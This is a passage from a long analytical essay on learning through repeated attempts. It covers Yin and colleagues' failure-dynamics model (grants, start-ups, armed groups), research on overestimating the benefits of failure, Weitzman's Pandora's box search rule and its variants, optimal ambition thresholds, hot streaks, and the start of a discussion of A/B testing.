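An extension of the model allows for applicants who misjudge their own work. The chance of picking an old version is proportional to (1 − x)^(−δ), where x is its score and δ measures how well the applicant can tell good from bad. Given versions scoring 0.9 and 0.5, an applicant with a δ of 0.5 picks the better one 69% of the time. If she consults three past attempts and α is 0.8, she matches the long-run rate of someone with perfect judgement. With δ at zero she picks at random, so her scores rise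 a little in the first few attempts and then level off. So in the model, quite noisy feedback can be enough, as long as it favours better versions on average.

### Grants, start-ups and attacks

The grant records cover every application for an R01, the most common research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The start-up records come from VentureXpert, a commercial database of venture capital investments, and the attack records come from the Global Terrorism Database. The p-values in the table give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want p to be below 0.05.

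| | Grant applications | Start-ups | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists, 1985–2015 | 58,111 companies and 253,579 people, 1970–2016 | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 groups, 1970–2017 |
| What counts as success | The NIH funds the application | A stock-market listing or high-priced sale within five years of the first investment | The attack kills at least one person |
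| Measure of quality | Reviewers' percentile score | Size of the first investment | Number of people wounded |
| First attempt against next-to-last | p = 0.00000001 | p = 0.060 | p = 0.027 |
| Wait after the second failure, those who later succeeded against those who didn't | p = 0.0003 | p = 0.007 | p = 0.094 |

If success depended on chance alone, the next-to-last attempt in a streak would be no better on average than the first. In all three datasets it was better on average, but only the result for grants is clear. The start-up comparison, with 579 first attempts and 548 next-to-last ones, misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The result for armed groups weakened from p = 0.00004 in the preprint to p = 0.027 in the journal.

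People who never succeeded did not improve in this way. Among people with the longest streaks (at least five failures for grants, three for start-ups and two for armed groups), Yin and colleagues compared those who later succeeded with those who never did. The two groups' first attempts were statistically indistinguishable. By the second attempt, the future successes were ahead in all three datasets, with p-values of 0.043, 0.005 and 0.033, and the others had not improved. The start-up evidence is stronger here than in the comparison of first and next-to-last attempts.

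The model also predicts that people who are progressing will wait less between attempts, because they copy more and rewrite less. Among those who eventually succeeded, the waits between failures did shrink. The nth wait was roughly proportional to n^(−γ), with γ at 0.36 for grants, 0.51 for start-ups and 0.67 for armed groups in the preprint. At 0.36, the tenth wait is about 44% as long as the first. Among those who never succeeded, the waits did not keep shrinking. The waits of eventual successes and of those who never succeeded already differed after the second failure, although for armed groups the difference could easily be chance.

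That early difference has some predictive value. A simple statistical model could use the timing of a scientist's first three failures to predict whether she would ever win a grant, without data on her publications, university or reviewers' scores. Its "area under the curve" was nearly 0.7, which means that if we pick at random one scientist who eventually won and one who didn't, the model ranks the winner higher nearly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

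For grants, Yin and colleagues could examine the components more directly, by extracting the standard medical subject headings from the abstracts of applications submitted after 2008 and counting how many were new each time. Among eventual winners, the number of new headings fell at about the same rate as the waits between applications, if a heading counted as old when it had appeared in any of the last four or more applications. This is good evidence that winners reuse their material. The records were too short to run the same test on people who never won. So when Wang says, in Scientific American's *Failure Found to Be an “Essential Prerequisite” for Success*, that those who failed may have worked more but made more unnecessary changes, he is describing what the model implies, since nobody has counted their changes.

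### Why the streaks are so long

Learning should shorten streaks of failure, yet the streaks in all three datasets had a fat tail. The model's explanation is that copying keeps people stuck. A version that has failed once will fail again if she copies it, so only a new version gives her another chance. As she rewrites less, new versions come more slowly, and after n attempts she has produced a number proportional to n^(1−γ). The chance of a streak of at least n failures is then

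P(N ≥ n) = exp(−(n/λ)^β), with β = 1 − γ,

where λ sets the scale. Statisticians call this a Weibull distribution. When β is 1 it reduces to the exponential that pure chance would give, and smaller values of β produce longer streaks.

This prediction is demanding because β and γ should add up to 1 even though β comes from the lengths of the streaks and γ from the waits between attempts. In one set of estimates in the preprint, the sums are 0.96 for grants, 1.05 for start-ups and 0.85 for armed groups, with standard errors of about 0.03, 0.18 and 0.15 respectively. The data therefore test the prediction precisely only for grants.

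In this part of the model, however, remembering past attempts raises average quality but doesn't bring success any sooner. Only new versions can succeed, and each is a fresh random draw, so someone who remembers everything needs as many new versions as someone who remembers nothing. She works just as long before she succeeds, with extra quick failures in between.

Long streaks of failure can also arise without any learning or copying if people differ in their chances of success. Suppose half of all applicants succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. About 17% will fail ten times in a row, compared with under 3% if everyone had the average chance of 30%. Yin and colleagues argue that, if such differences explained the streaks, people who did badly at first should have had longer ones, but the correlation between first score and streak length was very weak (between −0.01 and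 −0.11). The fat tail also remained among applicants whose first attempts scored in the bottom tenth. These are reasonable checks, but a single score is a poor measure of ability, so the correlation would be weak even if ability mattered a great deal.

Long waits are also common when nobody is learning. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds that the waits between records are heavy-tailed in all nine fields it examines, which include superconducting materials and Formula 1. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution produce heavy-tailed waits too. After 100 draws, the chance that none of the next w draws beats the record is 100/(100 + w), so there is a one in ten chance of waiting more than 900 draws.

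### People who stop trying

Yin and colleagues grouped people after the fact. They counted someone as successful if a streak ended in success, and as unsuccessful if at least five years had passed since the last failure without another attempt. The unsuccessful group therefore consists of people who stopped. A scientist who is losing interest, running out of money or moving to industry will probably take longer over each application before she gives up. The waits would then predict who is about to leave, whether or not she has learned from her rejections. Changing the five years to three or seven made little difference to the results, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the unsuccessful group would still consist of people who left.

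Some of them may not have stopped. A scientist can apply to another funder, and a founder can start a company without venture capital, and neither attempt would appear in the records. The start-up data also count everyone listed as an executive or board member at the first investment as an innovator. Investors often take board seats, so some of the 253,579 "innovators" were probably investors, and shorter waits between their companies might only mean that their portfolios were growing.

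The finding that has attracted most attention is that people who succeeded tried no more or less often than those who didn't. Yin and colleagues base this on the lengths of the two groups' streaks, which were statistically indistinguishable (p-values of 0.286, 0.175 and 0.995). But chance alone could produce this. Suppose that every attempt has a 20% chance of success and that 10% of people quit after each failure. The number of attempts will then have the same distribution among winners and quitters, yet a quitter who tried again would still have a 20% chance of success. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that winners are simply more stubborn, but it does not show that the people who gave up would have gained nothing from another try.

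The quality measures are also all proxies. Reviewers give a percentile score to only about half of the grant applications and reject the rest without discussion, so the comparisons leave out the weakest proposals. The size of a start-up's first investment reflects what investors thought of the company, including any founder they had met before. The number of people wounded in an armed group's attack depends on the target as well as the attackers' skill.

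Waits may shrink partly because of resources. Scientists with more citations before their first failure sped up more afterwards. Men sped up more than women, by 0.14 on an average exponent of about 0.35, which Yin and colleagues attribute at least partly to institutions. They also suggest that organisations learn faster than individuals, because the exponent was highest for armed groups and lowest for scientists. But when the preprint compared each person or group only with itself, the exponents were 0.37, 0.41 and 0.41, with a large margin of error on the last.

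The paper therefore gives no grounds for telling people to fail faster. In its model, short waits between attempts result from having good components to copy, but someone who resubmitted a bad proposal every month would have short waits too. Randomised trials that teach only some founders to test their ideas give better evidence about cause.

### Whether people look at their failures

Everyone in the model sees the score of every component, but in practice people have to be willing to look. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 studies comparing how often people expect others to recover from a failure with how often they do. The guesses were too high for professional exams, for patients after a heart attack or an overdose, and for learning from mistakes in general.

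People seem to expect failure itself to improve a person's chances on the next attempt. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024) reports that participants guessed 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on the second try, when 35% did. In another study, participants read that a student had scored 219 out of 300 on a teachers' exam, and only some learned that this was a failing score. Those who learned this overestimated the student's chance of doing better next time, while the others did not.

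The closest thing to a direct test of learning was a quiz for cancer nurses in which each question had two possible answers. The researchers told nurses when they were wrong, which meant the other answer was right. When these nurses took the quiz again, only about half answered correctly, as they would by guessing. Other nurses had predicted that 86% would learn. The researchers think people pay less attention to their own failures than others expect because thinking about them is unpleasant. In another study, participants overestimated how many people would ask for detailed feedback on their mistakes.

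These studies measure mistaken beliefs about failure better than they measure its value. Graduates with a 35% pass rate on a second attempt may still have learned from failing, since they might have had a 20% chance the first time. The supplement to *The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure* defines failure as not achieving a desired goal, which includes misfortunes that involve no mistake. A heart attack is a setback, but it isn't an attempt at anything, and it doesn't show the patient which habit to change. Failure can help some people. According to Kellogg Insight, Yang Wang, Ben Jones and Dashun Wang found that scientists who narrowly missed an important grant went on to do better than those who narrowly won one.

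The same researchers have a follow-up in press, "The failure gap", which consistently finds the same overestimate, according to McInroy (2026) in *The Failure Gap & Its Discontents*. Other teams have focused on a stronger claim that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach made in 2019, that people learn less from failure than from success because failure threatens their self-image and they stop paying attention. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, replicated the effect and found that it shrank when participants got corrective feedback. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people and found the effect again in the three that tested it with differently worded feedback.

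However, Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, argues that the usual task can't measure what it is supposed to. Participants see two symbols from an ancient script and guess which one stands for an animal. Whatever they choose, the researchers tell one group that it was right and the other that it was wrong. Later, participants see the same symbols and say which one stands for a lifeless object. Someone who ignores the feedback and just answers consistently will pick the symbol she didn't choose the first time. The researchers count this answer as correct if they had told her she was right, and as wrong if they had told her she was wrong.

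Spiller shows how large this problem could be. If half of both groups learn from the feedback, and the others answer consistently 70% of the time, then 85% of the "success" group and 65% of the "failure" group will be correct. This produces the same 20-point gap as the original study, even though both groups learn equally. He then ran the task with no feedback and assigned the 395 participants to groups only after they had finished. The "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%, although nobody had learned anything.

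A reply to Spiller in *Psychological Science* accepts that consistent answers explain the results in some versions of the task but argues that they don't explain the original one. Replications that use the same scoring can't show which side is right, since they would reproduce the artefact along with any real effect. The same problem may affect the nurses' results. If the nurses who didn't learn repeated their first answer 88% of the time, as Spiller's participants did, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had learned, which is still only half of what their colleagues predicted.

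### Feedback that shows where the fault is

Yin's model assumes that an applicant gets a separate score for each component. Funding agencies may provide something like this, since many have reviewers grade the parts of a proposal separately. Investors who turn down a company, or customers who don't buy its product, usually give much less feedback.

Suppose a proposal has 20 components with random scores between 0 and 1, and the applicant writes a second proposal from scratch. If she knows the score of every component, she can take the better version of each, and her average rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If she knows only each proposal's total, she can only keep the better of the two, which averages about 0.54. Detailed feedback makes the improvement more than four times as large, and this advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of components.

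The advantage of feedback can be even bigger when someone is adjusting a design that already works. Picture a hillside with n independent directions instead of the usual two. One direction, the *gradient*, leads straight uphill, and the other n − 1, at right angles to it, are level. A climber who knows the gradient gains height with every step. One who tries the n directions in turn needs n steps to gain as much height as the first climber gains in one, so with a thousand directions, 99.9% of her steps gain no height.

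Suppose a grower has 100 controls in a greenhouse, such as the temperature, the humidity and the level of each nutrient, and only a lack of iron is limiting her crop. If she turns one control up or down at random for each crop, she will raise the iron once in 200 crops on average. A leaf analysis that shows the lack of iron saves her this search, much like the clicks of the faulty lock. Once the crop has enough iron, something else will limit it, and without another analysis she will have to search at random again.

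She could change all 100 controls at once by small random amounts, rather than one at a time, keeping the total length of the step fixed. On average, about 0.08 of the step's length would then lie along the gradient. This fraction shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n, so random steps are less wasteful than the hillside argument suggests. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food quite well by swimming in a random direction and continuing if conditions improve, helped by having only three dimensions to search.

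The objection assumes that the searcher is limited by the distance it travels, as a swimming bacterium is. A grower is limited by the number of crops she can grow, however many controls she changes for each one. She could therefore give all 100 controls a full turn at once and raise the iron half the time, but this works only if the other 99 changes are harmless. If each of them had a 5% chance of ruining the crop, fewer than 1% of her crops would survive. There is also no natural way to convert degrees of temperature into grams of iron, so a step that is tiny for one control may be enormous for another.

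Half of all small random steps lead uphill, no matter how many directions there are, but the average gain from an uphill step shrinks as the number of directions grows. With 10,000 directions, it is about 0.008 of the gain from a step of the same length along the gradient.

Most people want a design that works and don't care whether it is the best, so they can stop searching as soon as they find one. That makes the search short if good designs are common, as the rule of 59 showed. But if only one design in a billion is good, they still need feedback to guide the search.

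The best counterexample is *simulated annealing*, a computer method that begins with nearly random changes, including many that make things worse, and gradually accepts fewer of the harmful ones. Engineers use it to lay out computer chips, which have an enormous number of adjustable parts. It works there because a simulator can test a vast number of layouts quickly and accurately, and it works best when solutions generally improve as they get closer to the good ones. Building the simulator and specifying what the chip must do also take a good deal of understanding. A founder who can test only a few products a year gets far less feedback.

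Measuring the gradient also takes work. If the grower can see only the size of the harvest, she needs 101 crops to work out the slope in every direction, one with the controls as they are and one with each of the 100 controls changed. The leaf analysis is valuable because it shows where the fault is without those 100 experiments. For a calculation inside a computer, programmers can use backpropagation, which works backwards through the steps and finds all the slopes with little more computation than doing the calculation once. They train neural networks this way. The method doesn't work on a greenhouse or a company, so people have to break the problem into parts that affect one another only a little, and work out which part is failing.

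The strongest objection is that this kind of understanding also comes from trial and error. The grower knows about leaf analysis because generations of botanists tried things, and when she has no theory, she still has to guess which part to examine first. This is probably right, and it fits Simon's view that all problem solving mixes blind trial with selectivity. But trials that reveal a constraint are more useful than trials of single solutions. Someone in a maze who finds an unbroken wall between herself and the exit can ignore every path that would cross it, including those she has never tried.

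## Which attempt should come first, and when should the search stop?

When feedback shows which part of a design is failing, the next attempt is fairly obvious. A company choosing between two separate, unproven technologies doesn't have that guidance. Examining either one costs money, so the company has to decide which to examine first and when to settle for what it has found.

### Weitzman's rule

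*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a version of this problem. In it, a searcher named Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Unlike the gambler in an extreme bandit problem, she knows in advance the odds of every prize in every box, as well as the cost of opening each one. She learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, then keeps the single best prize, which must come from a box she has opened.

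Her best strategy needs only one number for each box. This is the *reservation value*, the sure payoff that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If the box costs c to open and holds an uncertain prize x, its reservation value z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize beats z, counting zero whenever it falls short. Pandora then follows three steps.

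1. Work out z for every box.
2. Open the closed box with the highest z.
3. Stop if the best prize so far exceeds the z of every closed box. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose option A pays 10 for certain, option B pays 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and each costs 1 to inspect. For A, 10 − z = 1, so z is 9. For B, 0.05 × (100 − z) = 1, so z is 80. Pandora should therefore start with B, even though A pays 10 on average and B pays only 5.

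| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.05 × 100 − 1 | 4 |
| A alone | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| A, then B | 10 − 1 − 1 + 0.05 × 90 | 12.5 |
| B, then A if B fails | 0.05 × 100 − 1 + 0.95 × (10 − 1) | 12.55 |

Starting with B avoids the cost of inspecting A one time in twenty, an average saving of only 0.05. Someone who picks A for its higher average, takes the 10 and never inspects B makes a bigger mistake, giving up more than a quarter of the value.

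In Weitzman's own example, the risky option should still come first, although the safe one looks even better. A company can develop the alpha process for 15, which saves it 100 or 55 with equal probability, or the omega process for 20, which saves it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, has the higher average and the higher minimum, and varies less. If we ignore interest, alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140. Developing omega first is then worth 78 on average, developing alpha first 75, and developing alpha alone 62.5. Weitzman also made omega take twice as long and charged 10% interest per period, and developing omega first was still worth slightly more, 56.3 against 55.9.

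*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that helps explain why a z calculated from each box alone is enough to set the order. The argument can be pictured with a backer who pays for every box Pandora opens. In return, if she keeps a prize worth more than its box's z, the backer takes the excess. By the definition of z, the backer breaks even on average if Pandora always keeps such a prize, and loses money if she sometimes leaves one behind. Pandora now opens boxes for free, but she can't get more than z from any box, so on average she can't do better than the best of these capped prizes. The rule achieves this because when she finds a prize above its box's z, every closed box has a lower z and she stops. In the example, the caps are 9 for A and 80 for B, so the search is worth 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 9 = 12.55.

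### Why a wide spread helps

If a box holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, the formula becomes z = R − c/p. Consider three boxes that each cost 1 to open and pay 10 on average. One pays 10 for certain, one pays 20 half the time, and one pays 100 a tenth of the time. Their reservation values are 9, 18 and 90. Opened alone, each is worth 9. A wider spread adds value only when Pandora has another option, because she can then discard a bad result and keep a good one. When every box would hold the same prize, as in a search for lost keys, the best box to open first is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

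Prizes below z don't affect a box's place in the queue, because the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance that it will end the search. If option B paid 40 instead of nothing when it failed, its reservation value would still be 80. The search would be worth 42 rather than 12.55, but Pandora would still open B first.

This reasoning fails if she cannot discard the bad results. bensu contrasts stage and film with the example of a dancer's risky jump. Suppose the plain jump scores 6, and the spectacular one scores 10 half the time and 0 when the dancer falls. A theatre audience sees one attempt, which averages 5, so the choreographer is right to refuse. A film director who already has the plain jump on film and can shoot the spectacular one three times can expect the best take to average 9.5.

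The director Sidney Lumet, whom bensu quotes, recommended telling actors that a good take was already in hand even when it wasn't, because some of them only then dared to try something interesting. In Weitzman's model, having a good take would be a reason to stop sooner, since the next one has to beat it. But an actor who thinks the current take may end up in the film risks having a bad one used, and Lumet's lie removes that worry. Lumet avoided risk in the rest of the production, planning shooting days in fifteen-minute blocks and checking on the actors' drivers, who could ruin a day by being late but could do no better than arrive on time.

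Some bad results end the search. Weitzman shows that his formula also covers an old puzzle about a gold-mining machine that may break down for good after working any mine. The owner should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. If one mine holds 100 units with a 50% risk and another holds 30 with a 10% risk, the ratios are 200 and 300, so the smaller mine should come first. That order yields 30 + 0.9 × 100 = 120 units on average, compared with 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 115 for the reverse.

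### How long to go on

If all the boxes are alike, the order doesn't matter and the rule is to stop at the first prize above a single threshold. Suppose each box costs 0.2 to open and the average prize is 3. If the prizes follow an exponential distribution, the threshold is about 8.1, and Pandora needs 15 tries on average to find a prize above it. If they follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the threshold is 100, and she needs about 1,000 tries. Prizes above 100 average 300, so she ends up about 100 ahead on average after paying 200. Someone who stopped after 15 tries would usually do far worse. But few people can pay for a thousand failures, and the calculation doesn't include that limit.

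Weitzman lists the features of real searches that he left out. His Pandora can't abandon a project halfway, open several boxes at once or run out of time, and she doesn't mind risk. Most importantly here, she learns nothing about one box from opening another, so her results affect when she stops but not what she expects from the remaining boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when each result is evidence about the other boxes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. A scientist whose experiments inform one another therefore can't expect a rule as simple as Weitzman's, but she can still use its lesson that a long shot may be worth trying first.

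### Taking an option unseen

Pandora had to pay 1 to inspect option A even though she knew what was in it. In real life, she could often take it without inspecting it. Doval (2017) studies this case in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*.

Her example is a student who has offers from two schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so if he had to visit a school before accepting its offer, he would start with A. His expected payoff would be 2.5625, compared with 2.5 if he started with B.

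If he can accept without a visit, he should visit B first. When B is worth nothing, he accepts A unseen, because even the worst version of A is better, so a visit couldn't change his mind. When B is worth 3, he visits A in case it is worth 5. This plan is worth 2.625. Visiting A first is still worth 2.5625, because B is too risky to accept unseen.

Doval adds a second number for each option, the *backup value*. It is the sure payoff from an alternative that would make the student indifferent between accepting the option unseen and inspecting it first. School A's backup value is 2. If his best alternative is worth less than 2, he should accept A without visiting. If it is worth between 2 and 4, he should visit, because inspection is most useful when he is unsure which choice is better. If it is worth more than 4, he should reject A without visiting.

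With a third school, even the best order can depend on what he finds, so he can't fix it in advance. School C has a 5% chance of being worth 10 and about a 28% chance of being worth 1.5, and is otherwise worth nothing. He visits it first and stops if it is worth 10. If it is worth 1.5, he goes on to A and then, if necessary, B. If it is worth nothing, he is back to the two-school problem and visits B before A.

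Part of Weitzman's rule still holds when inspection is optional. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that the searcher should never take an option unseen if its average is below the reservation value of another unopened option. In the first example, option A's average is 10 and option B's reservation value is 80, so the searcher should still open B first. If B fails, she takes A without inspecting it, which makes the search worth 13.5 instead of 12.55.

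Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is otherwise NP-hard, which means that probably no method can solve every large case quickly. But they also report a result by Guha and colleagues that a searcher can always get at least 80% of the best possible value if she decides beforehand which option she would take unseen and inspects the others in a fixed order.

### A quick look before a full one

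Employers often interview a candidate online before paying for a visit. *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) adds such a cheap, partial inspection to Weitzman's problem, though Pandora still has to open a box fully before she can keep the prize. A cheap test can justify starting a project that would otherwise lose money on average, as with Kerr and colleagues' $110 project, but the test isn't always worth its price.

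In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, with values and costs multiplied by 300 to give whole numbers, a candidate has a 1% chance of being exceptional and worth 600. Otherwise the candidate is average and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 300. A visit costs 100 and an online interview costs 1, and the interview shows only whether the candidate is exceptional.

If the employer has nobody else, she should skip the interview. Even an average candidate is worth 150, so she would pay for the visit whatever the interview showed. If she already has someone worth 300, a visit without an interview would gain her 3 on average and cost 100. With an interview, she pays 1 for the interview and invites only the exceptional 1% of candidates, which costs another 1 on average, so she spends 2 to gain the same 3.

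By Aouad and colleagues' definitions, she should go straight to the visit if her best candidate so far is worth less than about 56, interview first if that value is between 56 and 400, and stop searching if it is above 400. Preliminary screening is therefore more useful late in a search, when few new candidates could beat the best one so far.

The stopping rule still holds in general. Each unopened box gets one threshold for a full inspection and another for a partial one, and Pandora stops when her best prize so far is at least as high as every threshold. If the highest threshold belongs to a full inspection, she should carry it out. If it belongs to a partial one, no simple rule covers every case, and Aouad and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard too. But in their simulations, the rules they proved were enough to determine the best action in more than 92% of situations on average.

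The difficulty arises because the searcher can skip the quick look. Kleinberg and colleagues studied projects whose stages must be completed in order, and for these Weitzman's rule needs only a small change. The searcher recalculates a project's reservation value after each stage and always works on the project with the highest value. She can therefore drop a project halfway, which Weitzman's original rule did not allow.

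### When to be satisfied

Pandora has no deadline, and she collects nothing until she stops. A career or a business pays along the way and lasts for a limited time, so every year that someone spends looking for something better is a year without it. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025), by Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, models this kind of search. The searcher tries a strategy and collects its reward. If the reward passes a threshold, she keeps that strategy for the rest of the time, and if it doesn't, she tries another. (This threshold is a level at which she settles. A threshold goal, where only reaching a fixed level counts, is a different problem.)

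If rewards follow a bell curve and she has 100 steps, her results depend on the threshold as follows, with rewards given in standard deviations above the mean.

| Threshold | Average reward per step | Chance of never settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.78 | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | under 0.1% |
| 1.6 | 1.66 | 0.4% |
| 2.2 | 1.17 | 25% |
| 3.2 | 0.12 | 93% |

The best threshold is about 1.6. Landgren and colleagues prove more generally that it is finite and above the mean. The searcher loses nothing by rejecting a strategy that yields the mean, because the next one will yield the same on average and might be worth keeping. If her threshold is far too high, she will try strategies at random until time runs out, which also yields the mean on average.

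Setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low. In the table, a threshold 0.6 below the best one loses 0.23 per step, and one 0.6 above it loses 0.49. Someone with low standards still ends up with an above-average strategy and keeps it for a long time, whereas someone with very high standards may never settle on one. The best threshold is lower when less time is available, at about 0.7 for 10 steps instead of 100.

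This is why searchers who compare themselves only with people who are doing better tend to earn less. Suppose the searcher judges what is normal by the top half of strategies, which average 0.8, and adds the usual 1.6. Her threshold is then 2.4, she has a 44% chance of never settling, and her average reward falls from 1.66 to 0.86. If she looked only at the bottom half instead, her threshold would be 0.8 and she would still average 1.30.

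Landgren and colleagues also find that when rewards are skewed, with most strategies poor and a few excellent, taking risks is more attractive but the best threshold is lower relative to the mean. Risks are more attractive because the searcher can drop a poor strategy after one step and keep an excellent one. The threshold is lower because the few excellent strategies pull the mean above the typical result, so even reaching the mean is unusual, and raising the threshold further lengthens the search. About 37% of draws from an exponential distribution beat the mean, and only 19% of draws from the Pareto distribution with index 1.5 do, compared with half of the draws from a bell curve.

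This second effect depends on how long the search lasts. With three steps, the best threshold for exponential rewards is about 0.14 standard deviations above the mean, slightly below the 0.15 for the mirror image of that distribution. With 100 steps, the best threshold for exponential rewards is about 2.2, well above the 1.6 for a bell curve, because the searcher has time to wait for a reward from the long upper tail. The advice to set a lower threshold when rewards are skewed is therefore safest for people with few tries left.

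The model also assumes that the searcher knows the distribution of rewards and never changes her threshold. A real person could start with a high threshold and lower it as time ran out, so early ambition would do less harm than the table suggests. But a real person often needs years to find out how good a strategy is, so each rejection uses up more time.

### Trying old ideas again

In all these models, an option that has failed cannot succeed later. Gwern argues that business ideas can, because the world changes. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could see a videophone, and for decades afterwards people cited it as proof that nobody wanted to be seen on the telephone. By 2012 Gwern's aunt was using FaceTime to talk to her daughter half a continent away. The early videophones probably weren't good enough.

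Virtual reality has a similar history. The pioneer Jaron Lanier blames the price of sensors, displays and batteries for his generation's failures, and no research project on headsets could have solved that. The parts became cheap once manufacturers were making smartphones by the billion. According to Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, someone could have built his device for a few thousand dollars in 2007, but nobody was paying attention. Researchers may not be much help in noticing when the technology has become practical either, because, as Luckey points out, few want to publish a paper concluding that their field should shut down for twenty years.

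Gwern suggests retrying a promising idea at ever longer intervals. If online pizza delivery fails, an investor might back another attempt 2.5 years later, then wait 5 years, then 10, then 20. That makes only four more attempts in 37.5 years, which limits the money lost on a truly bad idea. If the idea becomes workable t years after the first failure, the next attempt comes no later than about 2t + 2.5 years after that failure. The investor could also wait for a relevant change before each attempt, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of computing or a doubling of the market. If no founder turns up at the right time, she may have to find one.

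The reasoning comes from bandit problems. In *Thompson sampling*, a gambler chooses each machine with a probability equal to her current estimate of the chance that it is the best one. She chooses a machine that keeps failing less and less often, but the probability never reaches zero. If the machines can change over time (a "restless" bandit), she has to keep checking all of them at a low, steady rate. Gwern thinks founders as a group behave a little like this. A new idea attracts a burst of companies, most of them fail, and afterwards an occasional optimist tries again. He sees waste both early, when many similar companies fail together and investors learn the same thing several times over, and later, when nobody will try the idea.

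His examples are almost all ideas that eventually worked, which makes retrying look better than it is. Nobody writes the history of an idea that failed six times and would fail a seventh. The schedule is still sensible, because it limits spending on such ideas without anyone having to recognise them. It works less well where each attempt costs hundreds of millions, or where the first firm to succeed takes the whole market and a delay of several years means missing it.

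### Exploring before a run of good work

If people search and then settle, their best work should come in runs, soon after they stop trying new things. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked for this pattern in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. It measured the success of an artwork by its auction price, a film by its IMDb rating, and a scientific paper by its citations in the ten years after publication. It defined a hot streak as a period in which a person's works did better than that person's usual level.

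They then measured how varied the work was, by training software to sort paintings and films into styles and by grouping scientific papers that cited the same sources. Their measure, a rescaled entropy, is 0 when all works in a period belong to one style and 1 when every work belongs to a different one. The painter Jackson Pollock scored 0.59 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he made his drip paintings. The chemist John Fenn went from 0.55 to 0.25 when he began concentrating on electrospray ionization, which won him a Nobel Prize.

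The same pattern appeared on average in all three groups. Work was more varied before a hot streak, and less varied during it, than in the same careers with the start of the streak placed at random. Exploring without then concentrating on one thing made a hot streak less likely than usual, and so did concentrating without exploring first. Only a shift from exploring to exploiting raised the chance, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These effects are modest, since an increase of 20.5% would raise a usual chance of 10% to about 12%.

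The topic the scientists settled on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. This suggests that they compared several topics before choosing, which is closer to what Weitzman's searcher does than to stopping at the first success.

The evidence is correlational, though, and success may cause the concentration, since a painter whose new style starts to sell has good reason to repeat it. Some streaks are also really one project. One of the paper's examples is Peter Jackson's *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but he shot the three films together. The data also leave out people whose careers were too short to analyse, including anyone who explored, found nothing and gave up.

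The streaks are partly a product of the statistical model, which assumes that a career has a normal level and a higher one and estimates when the person switched between them. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found that this model often marks a streak where a scientist had no run of papers in the top 10%. Some of Liu and colleagues' hot streaks may therefore be periods of slightly better work, which would make the pattern less relevant to rare, very large successes.

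## Should a limited budget go to many small tests or a few large ones?

Pandora paid a fixed price to open a box and learned exactly what was in it. Most real tests give only an estimate, and a better estimate costs more, so a fixed budget can buy rough estimates of many ideas or good estimates of a few.

Companies with large websites constantly face this choice in their A/B tests, which show a new version to randomly chosen users. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) calls it the A/B testing problem. A firm has a fixed number of users and many ideas of unknown value, and it decides how many users to give each idea. Each test result is the idea's true value plus random noise. The firm then adopts the ideas that look good, and its payoff is the sum of their true values.

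### Ten times the noise

The noise in a test shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a test with a hundredth of the users has ten times the noise. A typical test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, has about 20 million users. It measures changes in the success rate, the share of searches in which users find what they want, with a standard error of about 0.03%. With 200,000 users, the standard error would be about 0.3%.

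A gain of 0.03% would be too small to detect in the smaller test. But a gain of 1.5%, fifty times as large, would be five standard errors above zero, and chance alone produces a result that high less than once in three million tests. Small tests are therefore good enough if most of the value comes from a few enormous gains, but the firm needs large tests if most of it comes from ordinary ones.

An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a short argument for when to run many small tests and when to run a few large ones. It assumes that the average idea is slightly harmful, so the firm adopts nothing without a test, and that the ideas' values have a Pareto-like tail with index α.

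1. A test with n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary.
2. The firm adopts only ideas whose measured gain is at least five standard errors, so it catches nearly every idea whose true gain is above seven.
3. The total value of ideas with true gains above a level x is proportional to x^(1−α).
4. Putting 7σ/√n in place of x makes the value of a test proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

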